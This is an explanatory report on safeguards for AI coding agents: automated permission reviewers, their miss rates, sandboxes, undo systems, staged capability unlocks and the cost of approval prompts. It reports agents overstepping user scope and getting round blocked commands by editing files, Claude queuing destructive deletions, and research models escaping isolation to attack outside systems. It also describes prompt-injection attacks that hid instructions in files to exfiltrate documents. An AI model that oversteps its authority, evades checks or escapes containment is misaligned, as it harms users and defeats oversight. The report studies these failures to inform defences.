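In Anthropic's own tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of those 52 actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions, as people do when they become more reluctant to refuse. The full reviewer has a *d′* of about 3.6 by the formula used earlier for people, twice the *d′* of the participants who judged every action in Yan's study. The comparison is rough because the actions were different.

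In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, when a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the reviewer may treat that request as consent to a force-push, which the user never mentioned.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in an early version of auto mode. Its 128 tasks made the user's aim clear but left open how far the agent could go. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went too far. One reason was that 37% of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the harness never sends to the reviewer. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

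Even among the 160 actions it did judge, the reviewer blocked about 30% of those that went too far and 32% of the acceptable ones, so it couldn't tell them apart on these tasks. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since then, and most everyday requests are less ambiguous. But a more recent paper, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), found that the reviewers in three widely used coding agents approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions when they worked from the user's original request.

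These results support Wang and colleagues' argument that a second model can't supply what a vague request leaves out. As the newer paper's title indicates, reviewers do better with an explicit statement of what the user has authorised. A developer could therefore ask the user about limits once, at the start of a task, instead of asking about each command.

### Tests with attackers and real sessions

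Anthropic arranged a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

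That total includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so a second set that Apollo withheld is a fairer test. On this set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version also missed 12% of this set, the improved one missed about 8%, so the improvement seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

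Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic didn't see, and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a data leak or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

However, the same models also resisted nearly every attack in bypass mode, where attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. The models therefore provided almost all of the protection, so the trial is weak evidence for the reviewer. It is better evidence for OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review on. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date.

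Ten runs of one scenario are also much less informative than ten different attacks, and real attackers revise an attack that fails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in a public benchmark. With 100 attempts and the chance to adapt, attackers succeeded 5–6% of the time.

Anthropic compared real sessions rather than artificial attacks. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode. Auto mode did better at every level of severity.

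But these percentages can't show how often harm occurs across all sessions, because flagged sessions are not a random sample and these came only from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data for training. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, there would be 7.2 harmful sessions under auto mode (3 × 2.4) for every 6.3 under manual approval, and auto mode would be the more dangerous choice. The ranking reverses once auto mode sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often. Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates.

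Gusto, the payroll company, found that about 10% of its sessions include a block, which Anthropic also cites as evidence that the reviewer is useful. False alarms could produce the same figure. If the reviewer mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 25 such actions has nearly a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

### Codex reviews only the boundary

Codex works freely inside its sandbox, and OpenAI's Auto-review checks only its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to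 ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* sets out the rules, which differ from Claude Code's in several ways.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project | Actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, mainly requests to leave the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and most tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results |
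| After repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| How a user can override a block | By naming the exact action, unless it is a hard denial | By approving the exact action for one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |

In synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overreached and 99.3% of attempts to run malicious code, expose secrets or upload data after a prompt injection. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block, and say that researchers often agreed with Auto-review.

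Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it gets, more than the 97% that people approve in Claude Code. So a reviewer can have a high approval rate and still catch most of the bad requests. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead auto-review, and it never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox. OpenAI doesn't regard it as a guarantee of security, or as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

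### Is an 11% miss rate good enough?

When Anthropic published its trial with 1,053 testers, Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubts that any reviewer could stop an attack hidden in a plausible instruction, such as a setup step that tells the agent to fetch a malicious package.

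The testers did worse, letting through 86%, and Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But a reviewer that outperforms a tired person may still not be good enough against an attacker. If each dangerous action independently has an 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 50% by the sixth attempt. Such a reviewer helps a lot if a user's agent makes one serious mistake a year, but a company that attackers target every day needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

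Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which is the purpose of a sandbox.

### What a sandbox encloses

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any password it managed to read, and without the file limit, it could alter the system and escape the network limit.

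The operating system enforces these limits on every program that a command starts, whatever the command looks like. Most players in Wauters's game approved `npm run analyze`, but the sandbox would have stopped the script behind it from sending data to an unapproved server. Claude Code rarely needs to ask for permission within the sandbox, and Anthropic found that permission prompts fell by 84%.

A sandbox also works when the dangerous instruction comes from the user. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that checks actions against the user's request would have found nothing wrong, because the request included that step. A sandbox's network limit blocks the transfer regardless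 of what the user requested. Auto mode's hard denial is now meant to block such transfers too, but it still relies on a model to recognise them.

A sandbox can't detect the purpose of an action. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to be able to reach Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Cowork upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic now also checks that such requests belong to the user's own session. Sandboxes have the same limitation inside the project folder, where an agent allowed to delete an old draft can also delete the only copy of a thesis.

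Sandboxes also take work to maintain. The operating system checks each request against a list of allowed folders and addresses. It has no way to determine that a new task justifies a new entry, so if the agent needs the company's database, someone has to add it. The task fails if they allow too little, and the sandbox protects less if they allow too much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts poorly fitting sandboxes as a factor in 41 of its 290 reports, including some in which agents deleted project files or leaked passwords that were inside the sandbox.

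Claude Code now uses the reviewer to spare the user some of this configuration. The agent lists the outside addresses that a command needs, the reviewer checks the list along with the command, and the harness opens those addresses for that command only. However, this makes the boundary depend on a model's judgement again.

Anthropic chose a stricter arrangement for Cowork because it doesn't expect office workers to understand shell commands. Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has selected. One setting lets the agent change files in a folder but not delete them.

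### Making actions reversible

Developers can also let the agent act and make its actions easy to undo. The user then needs to approve in advance only the actions that can't be undone.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, which puts the agent's changes in a temporary copy and leaves the real files unchanged until the user accepts the result. After each command, YoloFS lists what changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive locations, because reading a secret can't be undone.

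The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Ordinary Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the changes for normal behaviour, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often.

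The test had no human participants, so it can't show whether a user would have rejected the damage in those last three projects. The final review is a kind of approval prompt, and a tired user could accept everything. But it comes only once, and it lists what happened to the files instead of showing a command that might hide it.

Undo also works only within the system that provides it. YoloFS can't recall an email, reverse a payment or restore a database on another machine. Version control covers even less because it tracks only selected files, and an agent can delete the version history. Auto mode's reliance on version control to make project edits reversible is therefore risky.

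*Shall We Approve?* (2026) combines undo with automated review. The system runs a command, records its effects, and gives a reviewing model that record and the user's task. It keeps the result only if the reviewer allows it. The reviewer can judge a script by what it did rather than by its name. The reviewer also has to consider delayed effects, such as a change that will run the next time the computer starts.

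Some programmers keep manual approval for actions they can't undo. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic customers who use auto mode for most of their work. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, so he can read each comment before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto personally checks each action when the agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, but all three have kept prompts where a mistake would affect other people.

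Claude Code users can add an ask rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode, for example before the agent publishes code. But the rule matches the text of a command, so the same command written slightly differently can fail to trigger the prompt.

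## Does unlocking capabilities in stages reduce harm?

Unlocking a risky capability in stages prevents some harm because fewer people have it while the restriction lasts. Whether staging makes users or agents any safer after the unlock is much less certain. Developers can base an unlock on the user's experience, on the user's identity and purpose, or on the results of an earlier release to a smaller group.

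Each condition for unlocking the next stage should serve a specific purpose. Users should learn where an agent goes wrong by spending time with it. An identity check should show that someone has a legitimate use for a dangerous capability, and let the company trace them if they abuse it. A limited release should reveal an agent's faults while they affect only a few people. Meeting one condition doesn't make the others unnecessary, since a security engineer who passes the identity check can still lose a database to an agent's mistake.

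### Five levels of autonomy

A developer who wants to loosen control gradually needs a scale of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role the user plays.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
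| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs consent to a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only watch or shut it off |

One example is a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and does the data analysis. At level 4, the agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments, and stops only for things like a missing password. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level, so a developer can choose a low level even for a very capable agent.

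The scale measures how independently an agent works, which is separate from what it can do. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one that can make payments may need consent for each payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also sets an agent's independence separately from its permissions. A developer can therefore add tools or reduce supervision in stages, or do both. Changing one at a time makes it easier to find the cause if something goes wrong.

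Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or setting would require a renewal.

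In the proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. The testers then add more kinds of help until it reaches a chosen success rate, and the help it needed determines its level. An agent that finishes every task alone but leaks a password on the way would rate as level 5, unless the scoring counts the leak as a failure.

Certificates would suit a fixed product better than OpenClaw, which can rewrite its own code. Even with a fixed product, the level changes whenever the user changes the settings. Claude Code would have to be certified as if it were running in bypass mode, unless an administrator had disabled that mode. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent at level 4 is about as risky as one at level 5 if it needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of planted dangerous commands, so the gap between those levels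 may be small in practice.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. That shows other people find the scale useful, but it doesn't test whether moving up the levels gradually prevents harm.

### Does experience bring skill or complacency?

A certificate would set the same limit on an agent whether a beginner or an expert was using it. Giving experienced users more freedom makes sense only if experience makes them safer. The most direct data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which describes how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed.

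New users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work Claude does before handing back to the user), compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. Anthropic interprets this to mean that as people gain experience, they stop reviewing each action and instead let Claude work, stepping in when needed.

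The figures don't show that people supervise agents well this way, though it would be a sensible approach with a reliable agent. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt it, so interruptions would rise as people moved to automatic approval, even if they paid less attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the increase as small. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or how much damage they missed.

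The experienced users were also an unusual group. Anthropic's analysis of automatic approval included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start, and anyone who quit after a bad accident would be missing from the users with the most sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also acknowledges that some of the change may come from users adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves.

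Evidence from elsewhere suggests that people become complacent. A third of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But people may get better at choosing which tasks to delegate while getting worse at watching the agent carry them out. For example, an experienced programmer might never give an agent access to the company's live database, but also never read its permission requests.

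The number of sessions someone has completed is a poor condition for an unlock, because it counts careless sessions as well as careful ones. A short test of the relevant skill would be a better condition. For example, before an agent gains the power to delete files, its user could have to restore one from a backup. A user who passes has shown that they have a working backup and can use it to undo a mistake.

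Developers can also require an agent to perform well at one stage before unlocking the next. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) describes a manufacturing system with four stages: reading data, giving advice, carrying out controlled commands, and running the process itself. But good performance at one stage may not predict much about performance at the next. Summer Yue's weeks of running her agent on a test inbox resembled a staged unlock, though that inbox was probably too small to trigger the compaction that seems to have erased her instruction.

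### What new drivers show about delay and learning

Graduated driver licensing is the best-measured example of unlocking capabilities in stages. New drivers first practise with an experienced adult in the car, then drive alone under restrictions, such as no late-night driving and few teenage passengers, before they get a full licence. In 2011 Kelly Russell and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of these programmes for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health research. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5%, and crashes causing injury fell by a median of 21%.

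These are large benefits, but a rate per head also falls when teenagers drive less. Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall (2011) therefore studied later ages too, using fatal crashes involving US drivers aged 16 to 19 between 1986 and 2007. Under the strongest programmes, which restricted both night driving and passengers, the fatal crash rate was 26% lower at age 16 than with no programme, but 12% higher at 18. Across all four ages it was 3% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

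Masten and colleagues suggest two explanations for the rise at 18. Teenagers who went through the programme may have had less practice in difficult conditions by the time the restrictions ended. Others may have waited until 18, when most states let them skip the stages, and so started driving alone without supervised practice or restrictions. Other researchers have not always found this rise. New Jersey applies its restrictions to new drivers up to age 21, and an evaluation there found fewer crashes among 17- and 18-year-olds, which fits the idea that skipping the stages was part of the problem.

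For agents, the driving results suggest that a delay may postpone accidents without preventing them. Suppose users have a 1% chance of an accident in each of their first 50 sessions and 0.2% in each later one, and that they run 20 sessions a month. These numbers are invented. Over six months, 1,000 users with full powers from the start would have about 640 accidents:

1,000 × (50 × 0.01 + 70 × 0.002) = 640

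If the developer withholds the risky powers for the first month and users learn nothing meanwhile, users have 600 accidents in the remaining five months. The total falls only because they use the agent less. Accidents in the third month rise from 120 to 200, because the delayed users are still beginners when those who had the powers from the start have gained experience. This looks much like the pattern Masten and colleagues found at age 18.

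Now suppose users spend the first month practising safely and learn as much as they would have in 20 ordinary sessions. They have only 30 high-risk sessions left, and the total falls to 440. The waiting period is the same length in both cases, but practice makes the reduction five times as large.

An agent developer could let users practice approving actions in a sandbox with copies of their files, where they would see the consequences of a wrong approval without any real damage. A month of read-only access would probably teach them less, because they would never have to decide whether to allow a deletion. The comparison with driving is limited because teenagers also mature between 16 and 18, and because an agent may change so much in an update that some of what its user has learned no longer applies.

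### Checking who the user is

OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict their strongest cybersecurity capabilities to people and organisations they have vetted. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills a security team needs to find and fix a flaw also help a criminal exploit it. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, some of it legitimate. OpenAI has a similar reason for caution, since its *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

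OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary, lists three tiers in Anthropic's programme: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Higher tiers remove more blocks but require stricter identity checks and security.

| Access | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work such as analysing malware |
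| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on newer models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber, for authorised attacks that test a system's defences |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's newest specialised cybersecurity model |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individual researchers | Fewer blocks on defensive work |
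| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Fewer blocks on authorised attacks |

According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, an individual who applies for Daybreak Blue must be an adult with an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. The key makes it harder for someone with a stolen password to use an approved account. OpenAI may also ask applicants about their organisation and the work they plan to do, and passing the checks doesn't guarantee approval.

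After approval, an organisation's administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects. In the Codex app, the user then has to turn it on, as it is off by default. This extra step keeps the usual refusals in place when an approved person is doing ordinary work.

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data. Those with Defense Access must also adopt phishing-resistant sign-in by 15 December 2026 and stop using API keys, the codes that let a program connect without a person signing in. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

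Unlike an approval prompt, an identity check can stop a criminal, and an applicant can't simply pay an engineer to complete it. An approved customer could lend out its access, but OpenAI forbids this, and the hardware key makes it less convenient for individuals. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse. A dishonest employee of an approved company could still pass them, and an attacker rejected by one AI supplier can try another. The FortiGate attacker was already using several AI services.

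There don't seem to be public figures on how much misuse the checks have prevented. The case for them rests mainly on reasoning, which is fairly strong when a capability could cause great damage and few people need it. Checking customers does little to stop an agent from going beyond its assigned task. Even a careful, honest security tester's agent may attack the wrong machine, and fewer refusals could make that easier. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, which addresses this risk directly.

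### Releasing to a small group first

Anthropic released auto mode gradually, and each stage removed friction. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a research preview on the Team plan, with access for Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. Users had to turn auto mode on, and Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had set a different default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. Enterprise customers were among the first to be offered the preview, but they will get the new default last because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change. It promised to email them beforehand.

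The earlier stages did produce useful information. Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default, and the company describes three actions that auto mode blocked during this internal use. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. A developer would want to find such faults before a wider release, but Anthropic selected these examples, and they don't show how many similar actions got through.

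The safety data Anthropic published before the August change apply only to Claude Code. The company says it used the findings to improve auto mode across its products, but a programmer with version control can undo an agent's mistakes more easily than someone whose agent handles email. Results from one stage can be misleading if users in the next stage have different tasks and fewer ways to recover.

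A small release can also miss rare accidents. If each session has a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For large *n*, this chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So if 10,000 preview sessions pass without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million sessions would produce 3,000 accidents. A developer therefore has to keep watching for harm after the full release and be able to withdraw a feature quickly.

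OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to customers. A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Staff use is much riskier, since the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. One test replays records of past Codex sessions. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and revisits the monitoring warnings from staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

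These reviews decide when more people get access to a model, but a model can harm outsiders without being released if it escapes its isolation. In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another agent in training exploited a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since strengthened its isolation.

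### What a controlled trial would look like

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to get an AI agent's powers either in stages or all at once. Feng and colleagues offer a proposal, Anthropic's usage study compared people who chose their own settings, and Yan's experiment compared permission designs within one simulated day.

A developer could run such a trial with three groups of new users. The first would have all the agent's ordinary powers from the first day. The second would wait a month for the riskier ones, such as deleting files outside the project or sending messages. The third would also wait a month, but would spend it practising in a sandbox, with feedback on mistakes and a short test at the end. All three would keep the same automated reviewer. Comparing the first and second groups would show the effect of delay, and comparing the second and third would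 show the effect of learning.

The researchers would have to count harm from sign-up until at least six months later, to catch any rise after the unlock. They would need to include people who switched to bypass mode or left for another agent, as far as they could follow them. They should report harm both per person and per action, since a group can have fewer accidents just because it does less with the agent. They should also hide each user's group from the people or models grading the damage.

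The trial would have to be large, because serious accidents are rare. If 0.6% of users with full powers suffered one within six months, the trial would need about 19,500 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.4%. A large AI company could recruit that many. Business customers would be harder to study. Colleagues copy one another's settings, so the researchers would have to assign whole companies to a group and recruit more people.

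This design wouldn't work for identity checks, since serious attackers are too few and wouldn't stay in their assigned group. A company could instead hire testers to apply with false credentials or borrowed accounts and count how many of them it approves. That would measure how hard the checks are to beat, but not how many attackers give up after being rejected.

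## What does friction cost, and when is it worth the price?

An approval prompt is worth showing when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the likely loss of time and useful work. Herley judged security advice by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it prevents. For a prompt, the comparison must also include the useful work lost because people sometimes refuse actions that would have been fine.

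### A test for one prompt

A prompt pays for itself when

*p* · *h* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *V*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the proposed action is harmful, *h* is the chance that the person stops a harmful action, and *L* is the loss that such an action would cause. Their product is the average loss that the prompt prevents. On the right, *c* is the cost of the interruption, which the user bears every time. The last term is the average value of the good work lost, where *f* is the chance that the person wrongly refuses a harmless action and *V* is that action's value.

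Two examples with invented numbers show how much the answer can vary. In the first, an agent asks for approval before each routine command. One in 10,000 of these commands is harmful and would cause $5,000 of damage. The user stops 5% of the harmful ones, about the rate late in a session in Anthropic's trial. Each prompt therefore prevents an average of 0.0001 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $0.025 of harm. Answering it takes ten seconds, or $0.28 of time for a worker who costs $100 an hour. The prompt costs about 11 times what it saves, even if the user never refuses a good command.

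More careful reading wouldn't easily make this prompt worthwhile. If the user spent ten seconds reading it, they would have to stop 56% of harmful commands for the prompt to break even. If reading took 16 seconds, as it did for the short prompts in the consent ledger study, they would have to stop 89%.

Now suppose the agent wants to delete a company's live database. One such request in 100 is a mistake that would cost $50,000. The user spends a minute checking each request, which costs $1.67, and stops half of the mistakes, but also refuses 5% of the legitimate deletions, which costs $20 each time. On average, each prompt prevents $250 of harm and costs $2.66. It would still be worthwhile if the user stopped only 5% of the mistakes, or if only one request in 9,000 were a mistake.

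Some users already reason this way. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against the likely mistakes and "how catastrophic that would be". He checks each action by hand when his agent works on live systems. Anthropic made auto mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Choosing which commands to ask about can matter more than making users attentive. Suppose an automated reviewer flags 89% of harmful commands and 0.4% of harmless ones, rates that Anthropic measured in two separate tests. If one in 10,000 routine commands is harmful, about one in 46 flagged commands will be harmful. The same inattentive user, who stops 5% of harmful commands, would then prevent $5.44 of harm per prompt at the same cost of $0.28. Asking about unflagged commands would cost about 100 times as much as it saved.

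### When more prompts protect less

The test treats each prompt separately, but each prompt can make people less attentive to the others. Suppose a user sees five prompts a day about risky actions, and each action carries an expected loss (*p* · *L*) of $50. If the user stops 17% of the harmful actions, the prompts prevent $42.50 of harm a day on average.

The developer then adds 95 prompts for routine commands like the one above, each with an expected loss of $0.50. This raises the expected loss covered by prompts from $250 to $297.50. But if the extra prompts reduce the user's catch rate to 5%, the prompts prevent only $14.88 of harm a day, about two-thirds less than before. The change also uses up $26 of the user's time.

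The catch rates of 17% and 5% come from early and late prompts in Anthropic's trial, where differences between testers may explain part of the drop. The extra prompts would still reduce protection by about a quarter if the decline were only as steep as the fall from 87% to 55% that Vance and colleagues measured over three weeks of app warnings.

In general, if the existing prompts cover a total expected loss of *R*, a new prompt covering *r* increases protection only when

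*r* / *R* > *h*₀ / *h*₁ − 1

where *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the catch rates before and after the developer adds it. If one more prompt lowers the catch rate by a hundredth of its value, it has to add about 1% to the risk covered. The routine command adds 0.2%. A product team that approves prompts one at a time, each for a sensible reason, can easily miss this cost.

### What interruptions cost in practice

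Anthropic reports that among Claude Code's Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review).

This figure can't show how much the prompts had reduced output, because users chose whether to adopt auto mode. Programmers with more work to delegate, or with better automated tests, had more reason to adopt it and would probably have produced more without it. Counting pull requests also ignores their size and quality, and the work of reviewing the extra ones. A randomised trial that counted only work that passed review would resolve much of this uncertainty.

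Vorwerck reports that Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This helps little when someone is at their desk and answers a prompt in five seconds, but it helps much more when nobody is there. An engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. A single prompt at 10:05 would have lost him the night's work, so *c* depends on how long the agent waits as well as on how long the person takes to read the prompt.

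Experiments outside AI suggest that even a short interruption does harm beyond the time it takes. In 2014 the psychologist Erik Altmann and colleagues briefly interrupted 300 people as they worked through a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. In a 2008 experiment by Gloria Mark and colleagues, people who were interrupted while answering emails finished faster, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress and frustration. Neither experiment involved agents, but a developer who counts only the time spent on prompts will probably underestimate the harm they do.

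### Strong authentication in European payments

European payment law provides better evidence than any AI product because it imposed similar friction on hundreds of millions of people. Since September 2019, EU rules have required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means the payer must prove their identity in two different ways, such as with a password and a phone. Many countries gave online shops until 2021 to comply.

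The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that the fraud rate for card payments within the European Economic Area (EEA) in 2024 was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. For payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate was three times as high by value.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of strong authentication, because providers choose which payments skip the check. Credit transfers, for example, have a higher fraud rate with strong authentication than without it, which the EBA and ECB attribute to providers applying it mainly to larger or riskier transfers. Cologgi (2023), in *The security of retail payment instruments*, used a statistical model of Bank of Italy data to estimate the effect, and found that strong authentication reduced the risk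 of fraud in remote payments by 60%. That is smaller than the 70–80% gap between authenticated and other remote card payments cited in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the review of Directive 2015/2366/EU* (2023).

The European Commission cites a contractor's estimate of more than €5 billion in one-off costs to introduce the check, against almost €1 billion a year in reduced fraud. On those figures, it would take over five years to recover the investment, even without counting shoppers' time and lost sales.

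Estimates of lost sales come mostly from companies with an interest in the subject. Before the rules took effect, Stripe's *SCA study forecasts €57 billion loss in economic activity in Europe* put the first-year loss at €57 billion. Stripe, a payment processor, commissioned the forecast. After enforcement had begun in most countries, Rolfe's *EU failure average of 26% leads to e-commerce losses of €82 billion* reported figures from the payments consultancy CMSPI showing that about 26% of purchases failed in August 2021, which would put more than €82 billion of sales at risk over a year. The trade body EMA (2022) cites card-network data from earlier that year showing that 22% of card payments in browsers and 53% in apps failed to complete the extra check when the card's issuer asked for it.

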